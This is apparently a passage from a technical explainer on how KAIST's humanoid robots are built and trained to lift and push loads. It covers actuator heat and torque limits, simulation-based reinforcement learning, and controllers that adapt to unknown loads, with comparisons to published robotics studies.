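where T₀ is the room temperature, P the heat produced, R the resistance to heat escaping and C the actuator's heat capacity. The product RC sets the pace. For the four upper-arm actuators it works out at 14 to 20 minutes, so a one-minute lift ends long before they approach their final temperature. Short videos of robots lifting things, including v0.9's, therefore reveal little about how long the robot could continue.

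| Actuator | Gear ratio | Peak torque | Continuous torque | Top speed | Reflected inertia | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopping robot, knee | 20:1 | 320 N·m at 50 A | Not published | 10 rad/s | 0.37 kg·m² | Choe and colleagues |
| Hopping robot, ankle | 8:1 | 176 N·m at 50 A | Not published | 20 rad/s | 0.013 kg·m² | Choe and colleagues |
| RAIPAL, upper arm | 22:1 | 180 N·m for 26 s | 56 N·m for 30 min | 12.8 rad/s | 0.058 kg·m² | Kim and colleagues |
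| RAIPAL, forearm | 7.33:1 | 12.6 N·m for 15 s | 3.9 N·m for 45 min | 89.7 rad/s | 0.0005 kg·m² | Kim and colleagues |

(The reflected inertias of the hopping robot are calculated from its rotor inertias and gear ratios.)

The figure that matters most for carrying, the knee's continuous torque, is missing, but other actuators provide a basis for estimating it. RAIPAL's upper-arm actuators can sustain 31% of their peak torque. Rainbow Robotics, which developed HUBO with KAIST, lists a nominal torque of 50 N·m and a maximum of 140 N·m for a knee joint, or 36%. At similar shares, the hopping robot's knee could sustain about 100 to 115 N·m. This would exceed the 80 N·m of the loaded squat by a modest margin, whereas the 320 N·m peak suggests a fourfold one. The estimate is rough because manufacturers define "peak" and "nominal" differently.

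In *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, Sunbeam (2025) argues that peak figures are a poor basis for comparing robots, and that lifting in particular depends on sustained torque at low speed. Sunbeam proposes testing a joint after it has warmed up and reporting its safe torque at each angle and speed. None of the published figures for KAIST's humanoids are nearly this detailed.

Nothing published identifies the RAIPAL arm as v0.9's arm, so its 20 kg figure may not explain v0.9's. Kim and colleagues describe installing the arm on a full humanoid as future work. A connection is still possible, since Hwangbo's team made v0.9's arms and the same government programme funded both the RAIPAL arm and the hopping robot.

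If v0.9 did have two such arms, how long they could hold 20 kg would depend on their posture. With the load 0.35 m in front of the shoulders, each shoulder would need about 34 N·m for its half and up to 17 N·m for the 8.9 kg arm itself (taking the arm's centre of mass to be 0.2 m out). The total of 51 N·m is below the 64 N·m that the joint raising the arm forwards can sustain. At 0.5 m the total would be about 66 N·m, which exceeds that figure, so the arms could hold the load only for a limited time. The weaker wrist joints could set a lower limit in either posture.

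### Ways to reduce the heat

A larger motor needs less current per unit of torque, or has thicker windings with less resistance. But it is also heavier, and the legs have to carry the extra mass even when the robot isn't holding anything. Park's target payload for the factory humanoid is 25 kg or more, so the motors would have to support that load as well as their own added mass.

A better gearbox allows a moderate ratio without too much friction or bulk. Both KAIST laboratories settled on about 20:1 for their high-torque joints, a ratio between those of strict quasi-direct drive and conventional gearing. At the same joint torque, a given motor produces a quarter as much heat at 20:1 as at 10:1. The 3K gearbox is compact, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that two ordinary planetary stages in series can be more efficient.

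The ratio can also change with the joint's angle. RAIPAL's elbow has a linkage that gives about 1.65 times as much torque when the arm is bent as when it is nearly straight. The extra torque helps with lifting, which people usually do with bent arms. The elbow can turn faster when the arm is nearly straight, which helps with throwing.

Cooling raises the continuous torque without changing the peak much. RAIPAL conducts heat from the motors and electronics into the arm's metal structure and has no fans. Identical upper-arm actuators can sustain between 47 and 64 N·m, depending on where they are mounted. The racing humanoid's developers added metal plates to carry heat away from the hip, knee and ankle motors. Ségas and colleagues mention a humanoid that ran a half-marathon in April 2026 with liquid-cooled legs, but note that this kind of cooling adds mass, cost and power consumption.

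Changing the posture adds no mass. Ségas and colleagues trained a second policy with a penalty for movements that would eventually overheat the hottest motors. It learned to walk on straighter legs, which lowers the torque at the knees. With the same 5 kg load, the Go2 now walked for 174 minutes and covered 10 km before the battery ran out. Its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) similarly reports that a higher stance reduced the joint torques without weakening the robot's support.

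A humanoid could walk with a load in the same way, but it would still have to bend to pick the load up.

### Why available torque falls with speed

A spinning motor also acts as a generator. It produces a voltage, called back-EMF, that opposes the battery's voltage. Back-EMF grows with speed, which leaves less voltage to push current through the windings and reduces the torque the motor can produce.

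For an ideal motor, the torque constant also gives the back-EMF in volts per radian per second. The knee motor's constant is 0.32, so on the hopping robot's 67.2 V supply, its back-EMF would equal the supply voltage at 210 rad/s, or 10.5 rad/s at the joint. Choe and colleagues list a top speed of 10 rad/s. A higher gear ratio would have raised the torque and lowered this speed by the same factor.

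Kang and colleagues plot two limits on this knee's torque. At low speed, the motor's controller caps the current to prevent overheating, so the maximum torque is constant. Above a certain speed, the voltage limit takes over and the available torque falls as speed rises. The knee therefore cannot produce 320 N·m at 10 rad/s. The team also includes these limits in its training simulations.

Lifting stays well within the flat part of the torque-speed curve. A robot that straightens its knees by 2 radians in two seconds averages 1 rad/s, a tenth of the top speed. The sloped part matters more if the robot stumbles with the load and has to step quickly, because its legs then need both torque and speed.

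Heat further reduces the torque a motor can deliver. As a motor heats up, its magnets weaken, so it needs more current for the same torque, and its windings gain resistance, so each ampere produces more heat. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) describes this in a four-legged robot that ran at over 10 m/s for 86 seconds. As its motors heated up, they lost the spare torque the robot needed to stay balanced.

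## Training the controller in simulation

In KAIST's humanoids, the policy sets how much torque each joint should produce, many times a second. The team trains it by reinforcement learning, in which the policy controls a simulated robot and receives a score for each moment of the attempt.

KAIST has published the details for two earlier robots, the four-legged HOUND and the one-legged hopper, but not for its humanoids. The hopper is more closely related to the humanoids because the team built it as a step toward a two-legged robot. Park told Popular Science that the team went straight from four legs to one because an algorithm that could handle one leg, the hardest case, should also handle two. The team used nearly the same algorithm on the hopper as on the four-legged robot.

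### From sensor readings to motor torque

The control cycle that Kang and colleagues describe for the hopper has four steps:

1. The sensors supply an observation. It includes the direction of gravity, the body's rotation speed, the angles and speeds of the ankle motors, the last two commands, and the joints' movement over the past 0.18 seconds.
2. The policy, a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, turns the observation into a target angle for each joint.
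3. A simple controller converts the gap between target and actual angle into torque.
4. The torque moves the robot, or its simulated copy, and the cycle starts again.

No sensor on the hopper directly measures its body's speed, so a second network estimates it from the same observation. The network learns from the true speeds provided by the simulator.

The controller in step 3 is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller:

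torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

Kp sets the joint's stiffness and Kd its damping. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2023) used a Kp of 50 N·m per radian and a Kd of 1 N·m per radian per second for HOUND. With these values, a joint that is 0.2 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 3 rad/s gets a torque of 10 − 3 = 7 N·m.

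A joint under this kind of control behaves like a damped spring, which fits WATTBA's remark that v0.9's joints give a little when they meet resistance. A loaded joint therefore stops short of its target. In the deep squat estimated earlier, the 20 kg load adds about 19 N·m at each knee. At HOUND's stiffness, this would make the knee sag another 0.38 radians, or 22 degrees, unless the policy moved the target to compensate. A humanoid presumably uses stiffer settings, but its policy still has to learn to set targets beyond the intended joint positions.

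The policy can run more slowly than the joint controllers. HOUND's policy runs 100 times a second. *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) reports that its policy for Unitree's G1 humanoid sends targets 50 times a second to joint controllers running 1,000 times a second.

### Reward and update

In training, each step also earns a reward. The aim is to maximise the expected discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

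J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r is the reward at each step, E the average over many attempts, and γ a discount factor just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, and 100 steps a second, a reward one second away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Counting future rewards is essential for a movement like a flip, where the push-off leads to a reward only if the robot then rotates in the air.

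For ordinary hopping, Choe and colleagues reward the robot for matching the speed that a person sets with a joystick:

speed reward = exp(−5 × (commanded speed − actual speed)²)

If the command is 0.8 m/s, the robot earns 1 for matching it exactly, 0.82 at 0.6 m/s and only 0.04 for standing still. A similar term covers turning. Other terms penalise:

- sliding the foot along the ground
- tilting the body
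- high joint torques
- sudden changes in the target angles

The program adds the penalties together, multiplies the sum by 0.2 and takes the exponential of the result, then multiplies the speed and turning rewards by that number. A total penalty of −1 cuts these rewards by 18%, and a total of −5 cuts them by 63%. This part of the reward can't fall below zero, so the robot can't increase it by falling over early to escape the penalties. A separate "barrier" reward discourages the robot from leaving set ranges, such as its joint limits.

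The reward terms are hard to balance. Because HOUND's penalties grew with its speed, the policy tended to stop following fast commands, so Shin and colleagues gradually increased the weight of the speed reward. They also raised the maximum commanded speed from 1.5 m/s to 7 m/s during training.

After each batch of attempts, an algorithm updates the policy. The hopper's training uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each situation. The policy varies its targets randomly during training. When a target leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, the update makes that target more likely in similar situations. When the return is lower, the update makes it less likely. PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update, so a few lucky attempts can't alter it drastically.

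The critic can use information that the real robot lacks, such as its body's exact speed, because the robot uses only the policy and the estimator after training.

### A year of practice in four hours

Park's team runs roughly 400 simulated copies of a robot at once, according to Popular Science. Each copy falls and recovers under different conditions, and all train the same network. A high-performance computer simulates about a year of physical practice in roughly four hours, and Park said half a day of training is enough to get a robot walking.

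These figures are consistent. A year is 8,760 hours, so each of the 400 copies must practise for about 22 hours. To fit that into four hours, the simulation must run at about 5.5 times real time.

The HOUND experiments also used 400 copies. Each attempt lasted 4 seconds at 100 decisions a second, giving 160,000 decisions per update, and training took about six hours in total. KAIST hasn't said how many copies it used for v0.9. Other teams run more. *PRIOR* (2026) reports 1,024 on one graphics card for the Zerith Z1 humanoid, and *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) reports 4,096 for the G1.

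However, more training doesn't correct a simulator's errors. If the simulated motors are stronger than the real ones, a longer run only gives the policy more time to learn to depend on the extra strength.

### The sim-to-real gap

The differences between a simulated robot and the real one, known as the sim-to-real gap, make trained behaviour fail on hardware. Joint friction, motor limits and ground impacts are hard to simulate accurately.

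Park described two remedies to Popular Science. The first is to use the low-friction joints covered in the previous section, which leave less friction for the simulator to model. In the hopper's flip training, the simulated knee friction varied between 0 and 0.7 N·m, which is small compared with the joint's listed peak torque of 320 N·m.

Carrying a load is a harder test of this remedy, because gear losses grow with torque. The similar gearbox that Kim and colleagues measured lost about a tenth of the power when driving a joint. At 80 N·m, that loss equals 8 or 9 N·m of friction, more than ten times the highest value in the hopper's range. The flip training also varied the PD gains by up to 10%, which would cover most of the difference. But a simulator that models friction accurately for an unloaded robot can still be inaccurate for one holding 20 kg.

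The other remedy is to make the simulation more like the hardware. The team designs its own motors and has detailed data on them, so it can include their real torque limits in training.

### Simulating the motor's limits

The usual file that describes a robot to a simulator lists one maximum torque and one maximum speed for each joint. This lets a simulated motor produce full torque at full speed, which a real one cannot do. Shin and colleagues replace these limits with the motor operating region, the set of torque and speed combinations that the motor can actually reach:

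−V ≤ (R / Kt) × τ + ω / Kv ≤ V

−τ_peak ≤ τ ≤ τ_peak

where τ and ω are the motor's torque and speed before the gearbox, V is the supply voltage, R the winding resistance, Kt the torque constant and Kv the speed constant. In the upper line, the first term is the voltage needed to drive the current and the second is the back-EMF. The lower line is the torque cap.

The region is lopsided because back-EMF opposes the supply voltage when the motor speeds a joint up and adds to it when the motor brakes. When the hopper's knee turns at 5 rad/s, its back-EMF is about 32 V. The supply is 67.2 V, so 35 V is available to drive the current when the motor speeds the knee up, and 99 V when it brakes. A robot can therefore brake a fast movement harder than it can produce one, as long as it stays below the torque cap.

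During training, the program converts each joint torque to motor torque, reduces it to the edge of the region if it falls outside, and applies the result. Commanding an impossible torque therefore gives the policy no advantage. It can even lower the reward, because such commands often involve the sudden changes in target that another reward term penalises.

HOUND provides the best evidence that this works on hardware. Shin and colleagues trained one policy with the motor limits and another without them, and both reached 6.5 m/s in their own simulations. On a treadmill, the policy trained with the limits also reached 6.5 m/s, while the other reached only 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s. Removing the limits reduced speed more than removing either of the team's other two improvements, a lighter foot and a reward for an even gait.

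The benefit appeared only above about 3.5 m/s, where the motors approached their limits. The torque cap is therefore probably the more important of the two limits for a slow lift like v0.9's.

### Teaching the hopper to flip

Kang and colleagues used a front flip to test both the reward and the motor limits. The movement lasts two seconds, with the airborne phase set from 0.5 to 1.05 seconds. They tried three ways of rewarding rotation in that phase:

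| Quantity rewarded | What the simulated hopper did | Rotation speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation speed of the thigh | Folded and straightened its knee rapidly without leaving the ground | 8.7 rad/s at the thigh, almost no overall rotation |
| Angular momentum of the whole robot | Jumped with its leg extended and landed before completing the flip | 4.8 rad/s overall |
| Centroidal angular velocity | Jumped, folded its knee in the air and completed the flip | 10.6 rad/s overall |

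Centroidal angular velocity is the rotation speed of the robot as a whole around its centre of mass. For rotation around one axis, it is

ω = L / I

where L is the angular momentum and I the moment of inertia, which is smaller when the robot is compact. In the air, L stays constant, so folding the leg speeds up the rotation, as when a diver tucks. The successful policy went from 7.4 rad/s at take-off to 10.6 rad/s this way. During landing, the reward penalises any angular momentum that is left.

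Kang and colleagues say the momentum reward failed because it did not encourage the robot to fold its extended leg. That explains only part of the difference, because the policy rewarded for momentum also ended up with less of it, 4.3 units against 6.0. Its training seems to have converged on a poor jump as well.

The same problem could arise with lifting. A reward for raising the hands, for example, would pay even if the hands were empty.

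To test the effect of training with realistic motor limits, the team trained another policy with only fixed torque and speed limits. This policy completed the flip in simulation with the fixed limits but landed too early with the realistic ones, because it relied on torques that the motor could not produce at take-off and while folding the knee. The policy trained with the realistic limits completed the flip on the real hopper, whose rotation closely followed the simulated one. The team did not report running the fixed-limit policy on hardware, so this comparison is weaker evidence than HOUND's treadmill runs.

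### Protecting the gears

Motor limits cover what a motor can deliver, but a hard landing also sends torque back into the gearbox. Kang and colleagues estimate this torque in the simulator from the contact impulse λ, the force of the impact multiplied by its duration:

τ_inst = Σ Jᵀλ / Δt

The matrix J relates the joints' speeds to the speed of the contact point, and its transpose Jᵀ converts a force at that point into joint torques. Δt is the length of one simulation step, and the sum covers all contact points. The program averages the size of τ_inst over each control step to get the transmission load.

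During training, a penalty rises steeply as this load nears a set limit, and above a higher threshold the attempt ends with a probability of 50%. The penalty alone might not be enough, because an impact is so brief that later rewards could outweigh its penalty. Ending every overloaded attempt would stop the policy from exploring early in training.

The policy that broke an ankle gear on its second landing had been trained with a penalty for hard contacts, but the penalty did not protect the gear, partly because the ankle's linkage can redistribute the force of an impact between its two motors. With the new terms, the estimated peak load on the gear, at the motor's side of the gearbox, fell from about 21 to 17 N·m. The earlier load was close to the ankle motor's maximum torque of 22 N·m.

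The eight flips that followed caused no damage, which is encouraging, but one broken gear is a small basis for comparison. KAIST has not said whether it trains its humanoids with this penalty. The penalty could help a robot that pushes crates if the estimate also covered impacts at the hands.

### Randomising masses and friction

Some properties of the real robot and its surroundings remain uncertain even after careful measurement. Domain randomisation varies their simulated values between attempts, so the policy has to learn movements that work across the whole range.

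For the flip, Kang and colleagues varied the hopper's mass, friction and other properties at the start of each attempt. They also added noise to the sensor readings, including up to 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) on the joint angles. The two humanoid projects used similar methods:

| Property | Hopper | G1, *SafeGuard ASF* | Zerith Z1, *PRIOR* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | Whole robot ±15% | Main body ±15% | Each body part ±20%, plus −5 to +5 kg on the main body |
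| Centre of mass | ±3 cm | Not given | ±15 cm |
| Ground friction coefficient | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Motors and joint controllers | PD gains ±10% | Motor strength ±10% | PD gains ±10% |

None of these ranges would prepare a robot for a 20 kg load. For a 72.5 kg humanoid, ±15% of body mass is about 11 kg, while a 20 kg load is 28%. Holding the load 0.35 m in front of the robot also moves the combined centre of mass forward by 7.6 cm, more than twice the hopper's range. *PRIOR* covers a shift of that size but adds at most 5 kg.

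A wider range would include the load, but it could make the policy overcautious, because the same movements would have to suit an empty-handed robot and a heavily loaded one. The alternative is a policy that detects the load and adapts to it.

### What KAIST has published about v0.9

Public information about the humanoids' training comes mainly from the short press descriptions given earlier. Asia Business Daily also reports that the team developed its own reinforcement learning algorithm for the 2025 lower body.

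| Part of the training | HOUND | Hopper | Humanoids, walking and running | v0.9, lifting and pushing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | Published in detail | Published in detail | Press reports | Press report |
| Reward terms | Published | Published | Not published | Not published |
| Measured motor limits | Published | Published | Park's general account of the team's methods | Not published |
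| Transmission load penalty | None described | Published for the flip | Not published | Not published |
| Randomised properties | Mass, inertia and centre of mass | Published for the flip | Not published | Not published |
| Human movement data | None described | None described | Press report for v0.7 | Press report |

The team had used the motor limits successfully on two robots, so it probably kept them for v0.9. Shin and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the method would also suit carrying heavy payloads, but did not test this.

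It is less clear how KAIST used the human movement data. Developers usually reward the policy for staying close to the recorded poses. But a person moving without a load doesn't lean back to balance 20 kg, so either the policy must be free to depart from the recordings or the recordings must show people carrying heavy objects. KAIST has not said which recordings it used.

Training a robot to lift also requires a simulated object, with a mass, size and grip, and a reward for moving it. KAIST has not published any of these details for v0.9.

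The team's 2026 research does not describe how the humanoid was trained, but it offers hints. KAIST's *NEWS & UPDATES* describes a July paper in *Science Robotics* in which HOUND learned to choose between gaits on rough terrain. The team used a simplified physics model to generate 15.5 hours of artificial movement data in eight minutes, pretrained a network on that data, and then used reinforcement learning to adapt the network to difficult terrain. The same approach could in principle produce examples of lifting that account for the load's weight, which recordings of people carrying nothing cannot do. James-Rodil also mentions DynaFlow, a system KAIST is developing to let robots learn from human demonstrations, but nothing links it to the v0.9 video.

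In the 2026 KAIST paper closest to the lift itself, Kim and colleagues moved a 20 kg load along a hand-designed path, using fixed PD gains rather than a learned policy. They repeated their demonstrations up to ten times. An arm with strong enough motors can thus handle 20 kg without reinforcement learning. The harder problem for v0.9's policy is keeping the rest of the robot upright while the arms lift the load.

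## Controlling the body when the load is unknown

KAIST has not described how v0.9 adapts to a load or said whether its controller was given the load's weight in advance. The methods below come from other teams, which tested them mostly on smaller robots, and v0.9 may work differently.

When a robot picks up a box, its mass distribution changes within a fraction of a second, and the controller does not know by how much. A camera can measure the box's size but cannot show whether it is full. For the 72.5 kg robot assumed earlier, a 20 kg load held 0.35 m in front moves the combined centre of mass forward by 7.6 cm. If the full weight came onto the hands at once and the controller kept the pressure under the middle of the feet, the controller would have about 0.14 seconds to react, which is seven decisions for a policy that makes 50 a second. After that, even moving the pressure all the way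 to the toes would not stop the fall, and the robot would have to step.

A robot can gain time by taking up the weight gradually or by leaning back before it lifts. But the right amount of lean depends on the mass. If the robot leans back 7.6 cm for a full box and the box turns out to be empty, it has only 4.4 cm left before it tips over its heels.

When the robot pushes an object, the resistance depends on friction or wheels as well as mass, so the controller has to respond to the force itself.

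### Inferring a load from the robot's own joints

The sag of a loaded joint, described in the previous section, can also be used to measure the load. Suppose each shoulder has a stiffness of 100 N·m per radian. If both shoulders stop 0.17 radians lower than they would with empty hands, each is supplying an extra 17 N·m. With the object 0.35 m in front of the shoulders, the total of 34 N·m means the object weighs about 10 kg.

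However, a 7 kg object held 0.5 m away produces the same sag. Elbow torque can help tell the two apart. If the elbows are 0.15 m ahead of the shoulders, each supplies about 10 N·m for the 10 kg object and 12 N·m for the 7 kg one. Movement also creates ambiguity, because a 10 kg object accelerating upwards at 2 m/s² pulls on the arms about as hard as a 12 kg object at rest. One reading of one joint is therefore not enough, so many controllers use a short history of joint angles, speeds, commands and body motion.

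A history of readings also helps with faulty calibration. A constant error of 0.05 radians in both shoulders would change the estimate by about 3 kg, but comparing readings from before and after the lift cancels out the error.

Instead of programming these equations, a team can use the simulator's true values to train a neural network, as with the hopper's speed estimator. Here the network predicts the mass, or some other description of the load, from the history. *SplitAdapter* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Samsung rather than the KAIST team behind the hopper's flips, uses the last 50 steps to estimate the mass in kilograms. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (Fu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses only six observations, covering about 0.06 seconds, and summarises the disturbance as 32 numbers with no fixed meaning.

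Either way, the robot can't estimate the mass from the readings until the load is on its hands. In the Samsung group's simulations, the estimate settles soon after the lift, so the policy still has to control the body without a settled estimate in the first moments.

A controller can also handle an unknown load without a learned policy. *Adaptive Whole-Body MPC with Optimal Posture Planning for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an adaptive version of model predictive control, the repeated short-term planning that Li and Nguyen used for pushing. In simulation, the controller lowered the robot's posture to keep its balance while holding a heavy load. The experiments tested lifting 7 and 10 kg and walking with 7 kg.

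Fu and colleagues prefer learning because model-based controllers are sensitive to errors in the model and in the estimated load. That concern is reasonable, but the loads tested so far, including the 5 kg their own robot carried, don't settle whether learning is better.

### One policy or several

A single policy for the whole body can coordinate the arms and legs, but training has to find good combinations of targets for every joint at once. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* that this makes training inefficient for robots with many joints. Recordings of human movement narrow the search, but they do not include the forces between the person and the object.

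The alternative is to control the arms and legs separately. Fu and colleagues train a policy only for the legs, while a conventional program calculates the arm movements from the box's position. The arms then move precisely and predictably, and the policy has fewer joints to control. But the policy can't change the arm movements, so it has to treat them as disturbances.

Both teams try to reduce this weakness. Fu and colleagues give the leg policy the positions and speeds of the arm joints, so it can react to an arm movement before the body starts to tilt. Xiao and colleagues run the finished arm policy while training the leg policy, so the leg policy trains with the arm movements it will encounter later.

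The robot that handled the heaviest of these loads used a single policy. *HEFT* (2026) reports that the full-size L7 humanoid walked and squatted with a 24 kg kettlebell, lifted a desk and pushed a rack, all without switching controllers. During training, the maximum load depended on the movement instead of rising on one schedule for all movements. This makes sense because a load the robot can manage while walking may be too heavy in a deep squat.

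However, a person wearing virtual-reality equipment directed the L7's movements. The policy had to keep the robot balanced and follow the person's directions, but did not have to decide how to approach or lift anything. *AdaptManip* (Byrd, Baek and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to find, lift and deliver objects without a remote operator or human demonstrations.

It remains unclear which design handles loads better. Fu's and Xiao's groups each compare variants of their own design, and neither tests a single policy on the same robot with the same load.

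### Carrying boxes of unknown mass

The method of Fu and colleagues, called LALO, runs on Tiangong 2.0 Pro, a humanoid from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center. At 1.73 m and 74 kg, it is close in size to the KAIST humanoid at the National Assembly. The leg policy receives a commanded walking speed, turning rate and body height, and sets the 12 leg joints 100 times a second:

leg target = standard angles for the commanded height + correction from the policy

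A geometric calculation supplies the standard angles. When the robot squats to put a box on a low rack, the calculation sets the crouch and the policy only corrects it for balance, walking and the load. Training also rewarded movement that resembled a calculated stepping pattern, which the finished robot doesn't use.

The estimator gives the policy the body's speed and height, along with the 32 numbers that describe the disturbance. In simulation, its typical errors were about 5 cm/s for forward speed and 1 mm for height. The policy trained on 4,096 simulated copies of the robot while the arms moved randomly, slightly at first and then more as the walking improved.

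The simulated loads are a weak point. Fu and colleagues criticise other work for treating a load as a fixed mass on the torso, because a real box moves with the arms. But their own training added up to 10 kg to the robot's body and at most 0.3 kg to its hands. A 5 kg box was therefore well above the published range for the hands, and the policy presumably still worked because it had learned to handle heavier bodies, moving arms and random pushes.

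On hardware, the robot carried 5 kg boxes in a full-scale copy of a factory scene from the World Humanoid Robot Games. In one sequence, it walked with a box, squatted, placed the box on a rack and stood up. In another, it first took the box from a stacked pallet. It found the boxes with a depth camera on its head and needed no further training after simulation.

Fu and colleagues report stable walking but no success rate or number of attempts. In their comparisons, the height calculation and the stepping pattern sped up training. They did not test the policy without the 32 numbers, so it is unclear how much the load estimate contributes.

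SplitAdapter provides much better evidence on this point. Kang and colleagues started with a policy that controlled all 29 joints of a Unitree G1 and could pick up, carry and put down boxes. They left the policy's network unchanged and trained an add-on that adjusts the policy according to the load.

The add-on has two branches because a heavy box and a weak motor can both make a joint sag but call for different responses. One branch estimates the box's mass and the probability that the robot is holding it. Multiplying them gives the effective load, so a 4 kg estimate with a 50% probability counts as 2 kg. The other branch describes how the real robot differs from the simulated one. Each branch also produces 16 numbers to represent whatever the estimates leave out.

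Training uses prediction to separate information about the box from information about the robot. The object branch has to help predict the box's next movement, and the robot branch has to help predict the robot's. An additional network learns to predict the box's movement from the robot branch, and training changes that branch to make this harder, which pushes it to drop information about the box. The object branch is pushed to drop information about the robot in the same way.

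The branches then adjust the signals inside the frozen policy:

new signal = scale × old signal + offset

The object branch sets the scales and offsets in the earlier layers, which shape the overall posture. The robot branch adjusts the later layers, which are close to the joint targets. These adjustments have no effect at the start of training, so the robot starts with all the original policy's abilities.

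The training boxes weighed 0.5 to 5 kg. Kang and colleagues then tested 2, 4 and 6 kg boxes at heights of 0, 30 and 60 cm, with 10 simulated and three real attempts for each combination. A success required the whole task, from approaching the box to putting it down:

| Box | Original policy, simulation | With SplitAdapter, simulation | Original policy, real G1 | With SplitAdapter, real G1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
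| 2 kg | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 4 kg | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 6 kg | 15 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

At 4 kg, the original policy almost never failed in simulation but failed in four of nine real attempts. A heavier load can evidently expose differences between the simulated and real robots that hardly matter with a light box. Good simulation results with heavy loads are therefore somewhat suspect until a team repeats them on hardware.

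In simulation, the original policy lifted the box in 86 of 90 attempts but finished the task in only 71. On the real G1, it lifted the box in 22 of 27 attempts and finished 16. With a 6 kg box, the robot often lost its grip, twisted its torso or lost its balance on the way to the target. SplitAdapter's only failure on the real robot also came after a successful lift, with a 6 kg box from the floor.

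In simulation, an adapter that did not separate the load from the robot's other differences succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts at 6 kg. This was only slightly better than the original policy, so observing the history was not enough by itself. The contribution of each part of SplitAdapter is less certain. The complete system succeeded in 86 of 90 attempts, or 87 if one adds up the published counts. Removing the split lowered the total to 81, as did removing the assignment of branches to layers. Removing the training step that purges the branches lowered it to 84, a difference of two or three attempts that could easily be chance.

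Kang and colleagues kept the real tests small too, because repeated heavy lifting wears out the robot. Its arms have a specified payload of about 3 kg each, so the 6 kg box was already at the hardware's limit. The box weighed about 17% as much as the G1, which weighs 35 kg. The robot wore high-friction gloves, and cameras in the room supplied its position and the box's.

### Learning to push against a force

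Xiao and colleagues also used a G1, which walked while carrying 4 kg and moved a cart loaded with 112.8 kg. The forces on the robot differed much less than the masses because the cart's wheels supported its load. The 4 kg pulled down on the robot's hands with 39 N, and the robot started the cart with a commanded push of 40 N.

Their system has three policies, all running at once on the robot's own computer:

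- The arm policy moves the hands to target positions relative to the torso.
- The policy for the legs and waist follows a commanded speed and exerts a commanded force.
- A coordinating policy adjusts the arm targets so that the hands stay at a constant height and tilt while the body bobs up and down.

In simulation, the coordinating policy reduced the hands' vertical movement during walking from 3.5 to 1.5 cm. This matters when pushing a cart, because the handle stays at the same height.

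To teach the legs to push, the simulator applied a force to the torso equal and opposite to the commanded force. A robot that can barely walk learns nothing useful from a strong force, so Xiao and colleagues used a curriculum, a training schedule that gradually gets harder. The maximum force rose by 2 N only when the robot had walked more than 4 m against the current maximum and stayed close enough to its commanded speed and turning rate. The final maximum was 50 N.

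Training also had to preserve the policy's ability to walk without a load. Half of the practice used the current maximum force, 40% used a random lower force and 10% used none. When training used large forces almost all the time, the robot walked poorly with no force. The policy converged after about 8,000 updates with the curriculum and never converged without it.

In the cart test, the cart carried six water buckets of 18.8 kg each, and its handle was 0.9 m above a plaster floor. The commanded force rose in steps of 5 N, and the robot leaned forward without moving its feet. At 40 N the cart began to roll, and the robot then received a command to walk at 0.8 m/s. It also pulled the cart backwards with a commanded force of 35 N. To stop, it briefly applied a force in the opposite direction.

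In this test, the force was an input that something outside the policies had to raise until the cart moved. The robot did not work out the cart's resistance itself. An autonomous robot would also have to choose the force. Xiao and colleagues trained the policies only with forward and backward forces, so a cart that pulls to one side would be outside that training. They give no success rate for the cart.

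A controller can instead learn to withstand forces without being given any information about them. *VOFA* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to make a Booster T1, another small humanoid, push boxes to a chosen spot. An upper-level policy uses camera images to set the walking speed and adjust the arms. A lower-level controller, taken from an earlier system called FALCON, turns these commands into joint targets.

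FALCON's training applies random forces to the robot's hands and gradually makes them stronger. The controller does not receive the size of the force. It has to keep following its commands anyway, so it learns to brace when the hands meet resistance. Hu and colleagues trained a second version without these forces and compared the two in simulation:

| Mass of the box | Success with force training | Success without force training |
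| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 kg | 93.5% | 71.0% |
| 3–5 kg | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| 5–8 kg | 89.2% | 48.7% |
| 8–12 kg (heavier than any training box) | 69.0% | 32.0% |

A push counted as successful if the box ended within 0.3 m of its target and stayed there for two seconds. Without force training, the robot struggled to keep a steady push and often kicked the box, which made falls more likely. The difference at 1 to 3 kg suggests that force training helps even when the resistance is small.

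With the heaviest boxes, the robot trained on forces fell in fewer than 8% of attempts. In most other failures it stayed on its feet but did not get the box to the target, so better balance alone would not fix the problem. A version that received the box's exact position and orientation from the simulator, instead of camera images, succeeded in 88% of attempts in the same weight range. Poor information about the box seems to reduce success more as the box gets heavier.

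The real T1 pushed a large 5 kg cardboard box, loaded with up to 12 kg of weights, to a spot 4 m straight ahead. At 17 kg, the heaviest load was more than half the robot's own mass and more than twice that of the heaviest box in its training. Hu and colleagues made five attempts at each of four masses and report a success rate above 80%. When they put the extra weight on one side, the box turned as the robot pushed, and the robot walked around it to correct its course.

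### Adapting the posture during a push

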